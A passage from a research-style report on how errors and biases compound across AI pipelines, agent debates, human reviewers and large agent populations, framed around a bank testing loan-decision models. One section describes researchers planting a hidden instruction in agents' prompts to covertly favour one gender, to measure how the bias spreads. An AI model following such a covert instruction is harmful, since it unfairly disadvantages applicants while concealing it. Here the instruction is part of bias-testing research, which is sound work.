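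Recovery changes the result more. Suppose a chain has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and once off course, a 20% chance of recovering at each later step. The probability that it is off course levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%.

One error can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are still in the conversation. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns let it keep going for much longer, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same problem, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

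If one mistake ruins the whole task, the mistakes that follow make no difference. But if a bank has one model process 100 loan files in a single session, an early mistake can lead to others that harm later applicants. A test that starts a new session for every file would not detect these later mistakes.

### A hiring funnel

Gaps between groups can also build up from stage to stage. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply for jobs at a large employer, which uses a CV screen, a skills test and an interview. Women pass each stage at 90% of the men's rate.

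| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's pass rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screen | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Skills test | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,025 of 4,500 | 90% |
| Interview | 1,000 of 2,500 | 729 of 2,025 | 90% |
| Whole funnel | 1,000 of 10,000 | 729 of 10,000 | 73% |

Every stage meets the four-fifths test described earlier, but the whole funnel fails it. If three stages had the same ratio, each would need about 93% to keep the overall ratio at 80%.

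This calculation works because the pass rates in the table cover only the people who reached each stage. A company that sells a skills test would more likely measure the test's pass rates on a general sample of applicants, and using those rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose the CV screen and the skills test each pass women at 90% of the men's rate in a general sample, but everyone who passes the screen also passes the test. The two stages together then pass women at 90% of the men's rate, but multiplying the two ratios would give 81%.

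The gap can also be larger than you would expect from the separate tests. In an example by Dwork and Ilvento, half of group A is highly qualified and always accepted, and the other half has a 50% chance. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance, so both groups have the same acceptance rate for a single application. If people apply twice and need only one acceptance, the rates are 87.5% for group A and 93.75% for group B.

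The advantage reverses when applicants must pass every stage. If three such stages decide independently, 56% of group A get through but only 42% of group B, so group B's pass rate is 75% of group A's. Each stage would show no gap in a general sample. But among the applicants who reach them, the second stage passes 83% of group A and 75% of group B, and the third passes 90% and 75%. The less qualified members of group A drop out early, so the group's pass rate rises at each stage.

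A later stage can also be biased even when men and women pass it at equal rates. If women must meet a higher standard to pass the CV screen, the women who reach the skills test will be stronger on average than the men and should pass it more often. If both groups pass at the same rate, the test may be biased as well. To find out, the employer needs independent evidence of how qualified these applicants are.

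Funnels can also break the individual fairness rule described earlier. Suppose two applicants differ in qualification by 0.1, so the rule lets their chances differ by at most 0.1. If each of three independent stages passes one applicant with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, every stage follows the rule, but the applicants' overall chances are 73% and 51%, more than twice as far apart as the rule allows. Fairness is harder to ensure when stages have different purposes. For example, a student may need both a college place and financial aid to attend. The college may treat students with similar grades alike, and the aid office may treat students with similar finances alike, but Dwork and Ilvento warn that the combined process can easily be unfair.

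Correcting the total for a large group can hide a continuing disadvantage to some of its members. In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, a seller of household goods outbids an employer for the attention of new mothers, so too few women see the job advertisement. The employer responds by bidding more for women in general. Men and women now see the advertisement equally often, but the extra views all go to women who are not new mothers. The employer may be unable to detect this because it may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

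### Planting a bias in one agent or in all of them

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how bias passes through a pipeline by introducing it deliberately. Their agents predicted whether secondary school students would pass or fail a course, using one set of 395 mathematics students and another of 649 students of Portuguese. They added a hidden instruction to an agent's prompt, telling it to favour female students (or male students, in another version) in borderline cases without saying so.

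They compared three pipelines:

- A prediction agent works alone.
- An explanation agent first summarises patterns in the data, and the prediction agent uses this summary.
- A conventional statistical model also makes a prediction. If it agrees with the prediction agent on pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's estimate. If they disagree, a judge agent decides.

They measured how far the planted instruction shifted predictions towards the favoured group:

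shift = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's predicted failure rate.

For example, if the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Both changes are relative to the same pipeline without the instruction, so the shift excludes any gap that already existed.

With Gemini 3 in the third pipeline, an instruction to favour women shifted the mathematics predictions by 0.077 when only the prediction agent received it, by 0.103 when only the explanation agent did, and by 0.008 when only the judge did. These shifts add up to 0.188, but the shift was 0.366 when all three agents received the instruction. Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems amplify bias beyond the sum of their agents' biases, but their results for the other models don't support such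 a general claim.

| Model in every role | Sum of the three separate shifts | Shift with all three agents biased | Shift with a biased prediction agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.296 |

For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the joint shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Each test covered only about 79 students, and by a rough calculation from the published margins of error, only Gemini's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Gemini's difference was much weaker for the Portuguese students, where its separate shifts added up to 0.113 and the joint shift was 0.140.

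The last column is more useful to someone who has tested a single agent. In four of the five models, including Gemini, the full pipeline with every agent biased shifted predictions less than one biased prediction agent did on its own. Gemini's pipeline enlarged the biases measured one at a time inside it, but its predictions were no more biased than a single agent's would have been.

The results from the second pipeline don't support adding up biases either. With Gemini, biasing each agent alone produced shifts of 0.476 and 0.228, but biasing both produced a shift of only 0.497. In four of the five models, biasing both agents had less effect than biasing the prediction agent alone when the instruction favoured men.

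### Why a judge stops one biased agent but not three

In the third pipeline, a biased prediction agent can change the result only by disagreeing with the statistical model. The judge then decides the case and, if unbiased, can reject the biased prediction. On average across the five models, biasing only the prediction agent in favour of women had 74% less effect in this pipeline than in the second. A biased judge has little effect by itself because the predictions mostly agree, so it gets few cases to decide.

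When the prediction agent and the judge are both biased, the agent sends more cases to the judge and the judge settles more of them in the same direction, so the two effects multiply.

| Biased agents | Cases sent to the judge | Share the judge passes | Women passed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% | 2 | – |
| Prediction agent | 50 | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Judge | 10 | 80% | 8 | 6 |
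| Both | 50 | 80% | 40 | 38 |

The separate increases add up to 14, but the joint increase is 38. This fits the explanation that Wu, Jiang and colleagues give for Gemini's result. To predict the joint effect in its own system, a bank would have to measure how often a biased agent causes disagreements and how a biased judge decides those cases. It should also consider whether its agents are likely to share a bias, which is more plausible if it uses the same model in every role, as in this experiment.

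Using different models may not solve the problem. Bosnjakovic describes experiments by Li, Gao and Wang in which bias grew as it passed along chains of agents. In a chain that combined two kinds of model, bias grew faster than in one of the single-model chains and slower than in the other.

The effect of a planted bias also depends on the data. With a single prediction agent, the instruction to favour women had the larger average effect in mathematics (0.246, against 0.095 for favouring men), while the instruction to favour men had the larger effect in Portuguese. Wu, Jiang and colleagues note that each instruction worked better where the favoured group already passed more often. A bank therefore can't assume that a shift measured on one group of applicants will be the same on another. Naturally occurring biases may also behave differently from an explicit instruction to favour someone.

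### How much the arrangement of agents matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, on tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. All arrangements had about the same total computing budget.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
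|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents whose outputs are joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that discuss with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus discussion | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17 for independent agents cannot mean that they failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed on 53% of tasks. Measured by failed tasks, independent agents did 1.18 times as badly as one agent on average, and Kim, Gu and colleagues put the usual range at 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the last column's estimate did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features such as efficiency.

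The averages combine very different results from different tasks. A coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a coordinator lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Some of that loss probably came from dividing a fixed budget among several agents rather than from errors spreading.

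Systems in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. But the systems with checking completed about as many tasks overall as a single agent, so a lower error rate in the intermediate work didn't reliably produce more finished tasks.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much splitting a task into independent subtasks can raise the failure rate. If n agents each handle one subtask and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the system fails at most n times as often as one agent. A checker that catches a share d of the errors lowers this limit to n × (1 − d). With four agents and a checker that catches 75% of errors, the system fails no more often than a single agent. The limit assumes that the checker is equally good on every subtask and doesn't introduce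 errors of its own.

If agents also send messages back and forth, an error can return to an agent that had already corrected it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this much like an epidemic. An error initially spreads if

transmission rate × connectedness > correction rate,

where connectedness is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents read which others. For five agents that all read one another, it is 4, so an error spreads unless the correction rate is at least four times the transmission rate. The tester therefore has to measure both rates on messages that contain mistakes.

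### People who review the recommendations

Many organisations make a person the last stage of the pipeline, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person is supposed to keep the AI's errors from affecting the final decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

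Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. One third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The last third received them from a "fair" AI that didn't use those two traits. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had.

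The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, but this was still enough to change the result for women.

| | Gender bias in the professionals' choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | In favour of women |
| Fair AI | None |
| Generic AI | In favour of men |

Testing either component alone would have given a misleading prediction. The professionals alone favoured women, and the generic AI alone favoured men much more strongly than the two did together. Even with the fair AI, Germans still tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one, which suggests that an AI's bias adds to a reviewer's own bias instead of replacing it.

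Interviews with 13 participants help explain why reviewers may not correct a biased recommendation. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, calls for continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI and showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

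If the bank has loan officers review its models' recommendations, it needs to know how much those recommendations influence their decisions. It can give officers past applications with known outcomes and randomly vary whether they see a recommendation to approve, a recommendation to refuse or none. The results, counted separately for male and female applicants, would show how often officers correct a wrong recommendation to refuse and whether they do so equally often for both.

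## Small groups that discuss: comparing the group with its members

The bank could also let its three models discuss each application. Each model first assesses the file alone and gives a decision with reasons. It then reads what the others wrote and keeps or changes its decision. The rounds continue until a stopping rule ends them, and the system needs another rule for any disagreement that remains. Madigan and colleagues, for example, stopped as soon as all the models agreed and allowed at most five rounds. If the models still disagreed, the decision of the last model to speak was used.

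### What talking adds to a vote

A group can beat its members just by combining their answers, even if the discussion adds nothing. A fair test of discussion therefore compares the group with a majority vote on its members' first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. The copies voted again after the last round of discussion.

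| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the first vote beat two rounds of discussion only because of one set of arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the first vote still scored about 2.5 points higher than the discussion after excluding the arithmetic questions.

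Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which agents only count answers. Each agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and every answer the agent reads adds 1 to the matching weight. Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, with 8 on the right answer, and reads five answers that are each right with probability 80%. On average four of them will be right, so the agent's expected belief in the right answer is (8 + 4) / (10 + 5), which is still 80%. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual discussions can move agents towards the right answer or away from it, but the average change is zero.

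The result holds only if each agent's belief in the right answer matches, on average, that of the agents it reads. It also concerns the average member, and once everyone gives the same answer, the group is right exactly as often as its average member. If the bank's three models are each right on 80% of files with independent errors, a vote on their first answers is right on 89.6%. A neutral discussion that always ends in agreement would be right on only 80%, because it replaces three independent opinions with one shared one. Qwen's results fit this prediction, since after five rounds the group had fallen back to about the level of a single copy. Llama's groups kept roughly half of the gain from voting.

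Real agents may also weigh one another's reasons, which the martingale model rules out. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that discussion can beat voting if agents treat a well-supported answer as evidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that discussion improves accuracy on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also improves accuracy on average, by training agents to criticise answers well. Each result drops one of the martingale's assumptions, so none contradicts it. Experiments are needed to find out which assumptions hold for a particular group.

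### Counting repaired and damaged decisions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the effect of discussion into three parts:

gain over the first vote = share of cases where the vote is wrong but some member is right × share of these that discussion repairs + share where every member is wrong × share of these that discussion gets right − share where the vote is right × share of these that discussion damages.

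With the bank's three independent models, the vote is right on 89.6% of files, one model is right but outvoted on 9.6%, and all three are wrong on 0.8%. Suppose discussion repairs 30% of the outvoted cases and none of the cases where all three are wrong. Accuracy then rises by 1.1 percentage points if discussion damages 2% of the decisions that were already right, but falls by 0.7 points if it damages 4%. When the vote is already right on most files, discussion has many more right decisions to damage than wrong ones to repair, so the damage rate needs careful measurement. The bank can get the damage rate and both repair rates by saving each model's decision before the discussion starts.

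In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of groups of four small models by about two percentage points. Their system ended with a judge that could overrule the vote, so they also applied this judge directly to the first answers, which raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. After three rounds of discussion, accuracy reached 78.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, however, all four groups built from the model OLMo did worse after discussion than in their first vote, although on 3% to 6% of the problems the vote was wrong but a member had the right answer.

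They also tested directly whether agents do more than count answers. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, removed every mention of the answer, and showed them to an agent. The correct arguments moved the agent further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did, which would not happen if the agent only counted answers.

Discussion may change few of the members' answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile changed how much agreement the models expressed. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, members ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. These questions have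 no right answer, so models may hold their positions more firmly than they would on a loan file. If the bank's models behave the same way, a vote on their first answers will predict nearly all of the group's decisions.

### Twenty groups that assessed income and credit

Madigan and colleagues tested whether discussion changes group disparity. They built 12 groups of models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and eight to predict whether customers of a German bank are a high credit risk. Most groups had three different models. The models discussed either by building on a shared record of everything said so far or by each writing a draft before reading the others' drafts. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women for three of the income groups, including the one from the start of this report.

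| Members | Members' gaps | Group with shared record | Group with drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group has a larger gap than any of its members, the second has a smaller one, and the third's gap falls within its members' range. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members. They also calculated how much each group's gap differed from each member's, as a percentage of the member's gap. The median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% reduction for income and an 8% reduction for credit, but some increases were large. For income, one comparison in 20 showed an increase of more than 38%, and one in 100 showed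 more than 129%. In the most extreme groups, the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) was about ten times a member's.

The members' measured biases may still be informative about the group's, because the income test had only 488 records. If about a third of them are women, as in the full dataset, and accuracy is around 80%, the standard error of an accuracy gap is close to 0.04. When the measured gap is 0.11, the true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.19. That margin of error is larger than the 0.021 by which the first group exceeded its most biased member.

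The true uncertainty about that difference is smaller, because the group and its members judged the same people and much of the noise cancels. If a group and a member disagree so that one is right and the other wrong on 10% of records, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.03. If this happens on 5% of records, it is about 0.02. Even with these smaller standard errors, chance could easily produce a change of 0.021.

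The full results contain 21 accuracy gaps for income groups. Twelve lie within the range of the members' gaps, and none lies more than 0.021 outside it. Using the average of the members' gaps to predict each group's gap would have been off by 0.016 on average and 0.036 at worst. These small errors don't prove that members' gaps predict the group's, because the members were so alike that guessing 0.112 for every group would have been off by only 0.018. The experiment therefore can't show whether choosing less biased members would give a less biased group, and the same problem arises with other components that differ little.

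The tenfold increases come from dividing by a number close to zero. Grok 4 had a precision gap of only 0.023, and a group that included it had a gap of 0.256, which counts as an increase of more than 1,000%. But the other two members had gaps of 0.153 and 0.277, so the group was less biased than one of its members. A bank can avoid this problem by comparing gaps in percentage points.

The published percentiles for credit need even more caution. According to them, the top 1% of increases in the precision gap exceed 414%, but in the full credit results no group has a precision gap even 50% larger than one of its members'.

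One change in the income data was large and fairly consistent. The gap in recall, the share of high earners that the system identifies, was typically 80% smaller for a group than for a member. It was 0.016 or less in 13 of the 21 results, while no single model had a gap below 0.023. However, if the sample resembles the full dataset, it contains only about 18 high-earning women, so a different prediction for one of them would change the gap by more than 0.05. All the groups also judged the same women, so the 13 results are not independent.

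Discussion may not have caused the change, either. The models were told not to give reasoning when they worked alone, but were asked for reasons in the groups. To isolate the effect of discussion, a tester would have to let the single models reason too, and then compare each group with a majority vote of its members' separate answers. A vote can widen a gap without any discussion, as the earlier examples showed.

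The results are therefore a good reason to test a group directly, because a difference of a few points can decide whether a system meets a standard. But they are weak evidence that discussion produces bias unrelated to the members' own biases.

### Groups that judge moral questions

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, avoided the problem with the prompts by giving single models and groups the same instructions. They asked both for a short reason and also told the single models that they were part of a group. Six models from different developers rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 90 moral statements, for example about whether it is acceptable to harm some people for a greater good. Groups of six then discussed each statement for four rounds, and the group's answer was the average of its members' last ratings. Each group consisted of either six copies of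 one model or one copy of each model.

Without discussion, we would expect a group's rating to be its members' average, but the groups' ratings differed from it. Most models' ratings changed when copies of the same model discussed the statements, often moving towards the ends of the scale, and mixed groups showed a similar tendency. In other groups, a supervising model guided the members towards agreement, but their reasoning didn't consistently move towards the supervisor's.

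Erisken and colleagues conclude that single models don't reliably predict groups, but a shift in ratings alone doesn't show this. If discussion always moved ratings half a point further from the middle, a tester could measure that shift once and predict other groups well. Part of the conformity also came from the design, because the researchers chose a prompt that made most groups agree within four rounds.

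The researchers also reworded the questions, reversing each statement and the answer scale together so that a consistent model would get the same score. Many scores for both groups and single models changed considerably, sometimes crossing to the other side of neutral. A bias measured with one wording may therefore be weak evidence about a group or a single model.

### Facts that only one member knows

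So far, every member had the same information. Suppose instead that the bank can lend to either a bakery or a garage, and four models each read a different set of documents. Every set contains the same three points in favour of the garage, plus one point in favour of the bakery that is in no other set. Each model therefore picks the garage, by three points to one, although the seven points together favour the bakery by four to three. A vote on first answers would choose the garage, so the group can reach the right answer only through discussion.

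Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups have long struggled with it. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in which groups discussed far more of what everyone knew than of what only one member knew. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people also tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported such an experiment with groups of four copies of a Claude model. The groups chose between two options in hiring, investment and property decisions, with 400 trials per model. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Groups of most models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 were right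 about 85% of the time.

The single-agent score was close to 100% for every model, so it can't explain the difference between 17% and 85%. That test measures whether an agent can weigh the facts it is given. Members of a group also need to mention facts that nobody has asked for and change their minds when one colleague contradicts an apparent consensus, neither of which comes up when an agent works alone.

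In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found the same gap in 15 models from four developers. On 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The agents that did best alone didn't reliably form the best groups. To find the cause, the researchers had every agent state everything it knew in the first round on 18 of the tasks.

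| | Ordinary discussion | All facts stated first | Structured discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 98.2% | 72.7% |

The agents used one another's facts very well when they had them early, so most of the failure came from poor sharing. In the structured discussion, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then later summarise the evidence before voting. This recovered most of the loss, even though the agents were not told that their information differed. Asking GPT-4.1's agents to share everything worked less well, raising accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks.

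Facts can also drop out of a discussion after someone has mentioned them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) selected cases that a model judged correctly with the full context and had a group discuss them. The group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of these cases.

Other groups hear the decisive view but give it too little weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert, even when they knew who the expert was, because they looked for a compromise. This tendency to compromise also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead them. Anthropic also describes this trade-off, noting that an agent that readily believes a lone dissenter will also more readily believe a liar.

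Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separated silence from conformity by asking each agent for its answer privately as well as in the discussion. In their theory, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if the rate at which dissenters publicly side with the majority stays below

net correction rate / (net correction rate + adoption rate).

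The net correction rate is the rate at which agents who meet disagreement switch from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they switch from right to wrong. The adoption rate is how often an agent that publicly sides with the majority also gives the majority's answer in private. With a net correction rate of 0.6 and an adoption rate of 0.5, the limit is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%.

In nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to side with the majority, discussion lost nearly all its benefit. But preventing agents from siding with the majority helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in private as in public. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning increased the benefit of discussion, since reasoning models more often adopted the majority's answer privately. A setting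 that helps a model working alone can therefore make its group worse.

The bank can find out which failure affects its own group by running the same split files in three ways: with one model that has all the facts, with a group whose members must state all their facts first, and with an ordinary discussion. If the group that states its facts first does worse than the single model, the models give too little weight to what others tell them. If the ordinary discussion does worse than the group that states its facts first, facts come out too late or not at all.

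## Large populations of agents: finding biases that no agent shows alone

Thousands of agents may trade, share code or set prices without discussing anything as a group. If each agent adjusts to the few others it interacts with, the population can develop a shared habit. That habit can be biased even if tests of individual agents found no bias.

The simplest experiment of this kind is the naming game, in which agents try to choose the same word as a partner. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with populations of 24 copies of one language model. Each meeting goes as follows:

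1. The computer picks two agents at random and shows both the same letters, each time in a random order.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing its partner's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what its partner chose. It remembers its last five meetings.

The agents had no information that they belonged to a population, and they received no reward for population-wide agreement. The populations still settled on a single letter, and those with 200 agents did so about as quickly as small ones.

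Some letters won much more often than others, whereas every letter should win equally often if the agents had no preferences. The winners also differed between models. Part of this came from preferences that single agents already had. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents mostly started with A, and the population always settled on A. But when the only letters were Q and M, populations of every model still favoured one of the two, even though none of the four models had a significant preference in its first choice.

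For example, Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with no preference. M's share was 48.7% at the second meeting but 56.3% at the third, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

The differences between mirrored histories are the more likely cause. The first choices can't rule out a true preference for M of a point or so, which a population might enlarge, but the differences between histories are far larger. They also appear in a single agent if the tester gives it a few past meetings to remember, but the usual test misses them because the agent's memory is empty.

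### How the number of agents changes the result

An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given each memory. They then used these tables of probabilities to simulate populations, and the simulations closely matched populations of real models. The tables contain only measurements of single agents, so component measurements predicted the system's behavior in this case.

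The simulations used 11 pairs of words with social meanings. In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Llama and GPT-4o agents that preferred "Mexican" to "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than expected from that preference alone. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African". Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" mostly settled on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

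The number of agents strongly affected the outcome. GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A test with three agents would have suggested only a mild lean toward a word that a large population is almost certain to settle on. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

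These populations only had to agree on a word, so the results don't show that the agents would treat any group of people worse. Size also has different effects in other settings. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), most agents privately opposed a policy but had instructions to fit in, and 55% to 65% conformed whether the group had 10 members or 40. Very large groups may also fail to agree. In an experiment described in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), every agent saw everyone else's choice. Llama 3 70B agents could agree in groups of up to about 30 and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree in a group of 1,000.

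### Why a small bias can take over

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains such results with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, which count as +1 and −1. The average choice, m, is 0 if the population is evenly split and 1 if everyone chooses the first option. In its simplest form, the model says that the population settles where

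m = tanh(J × m + h).

Here h is the individual bias, J is conformity (how strongly an agent follows the majority), and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The table shows the effect of a tiny individual bias, h = 0.01, in a large population that starts almost evenly split.

| Conformity J | Collective bias m | Share choosing the favoured option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
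| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% |

At J = 0.5, agents respond to the first lean of 0.01 by adding half that amount, then a quarter, then an eighth, so the total never exceeds 0.02. At J = 1.5, each addition is 1.5 times the last, so the lean keeps growing until nearly everyone agrees. The critical level of conformity is therefore J = 1. A tester who measured only h would get 0.01 in every row.

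The model also explains why larger populations are more predictable. At J = 1.5, a population can settle on the option that isn't favoured, at m = −0.85, if its first choices happen to put m below about −0.02. This is less likely in larger populations because random variation in the first choices averages out, as it does in averaged scores, but the bias remains. If chance plays no part after those first choices, the favoured option wins in about 62% of populations of 100 agents, 83% of those with 1,000 and 99.9% of those with 10,000.

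In Okawa's full model, J rises with the number of other agents that each agent reads and falls as the sampling temperature rises. Small groups change more gradually around the critical level than the table suggests. Okawa tested the effect of temperature on ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano choosing shares to buy, and on groups of six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judging answers by both models. At temperatures below 0.5, the investors agreed on portfolios dominated by US companies, the judges collectively favoured their own model's answers, and returns and accuracy were lower. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted their initial biases better.

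A low temperature also makes a lone agent pick its favourite option more consistently, so a biased final decision doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another. The bias grew within the first one or two rounds of discussion, which is better evidence that they did. But conformity can't explain every case. When Okawa estimated conformity from models assigning tasks to a man or a woman, the GPT models' values were negative, meaning they leaned away from the majority.

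Mixing models weakened the effect. Groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) ended with an average choice between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the model and on how much bias Okawa had added. Groups with one copy of each ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Okawa closely predicted the mixed groups' results from each model's bias and conformity, estimated in groups of identical copies. But like averaging, mixing doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

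### Populations stuck on the option they like less

When agents conform strongly, a population's history can matter more than its members' preferences. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They showed each agent a list of all the others' positions and asked for its own. They varied the size of the majority to measure how each model responded, and nearly all the responses followed the same S-shaped curve.

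From each curve, they calculated whether a population could get stuck on the position its members favoured less. This requires conformity (J) above 1 and a bias (h) below a certain limit. At J = 1.5, the limit is about h = 0.21, so a population could stay with one option even if each agent would choose the other up to 60% of the time when the rest are evenly split.

De Marzo and colleagues checked the calculation by starting populations of 50 with 95% of agents on the less favoured position. The calculated limit correctly separated the cases that stayed there from those that recovered. More than 60% of the pairs were at risk for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They also temporarily added agents that never changed their position. On one question about how to classify gender, 35 such agents moved 50 Gemma agents to the opposite side, where they stayed after the added agents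 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

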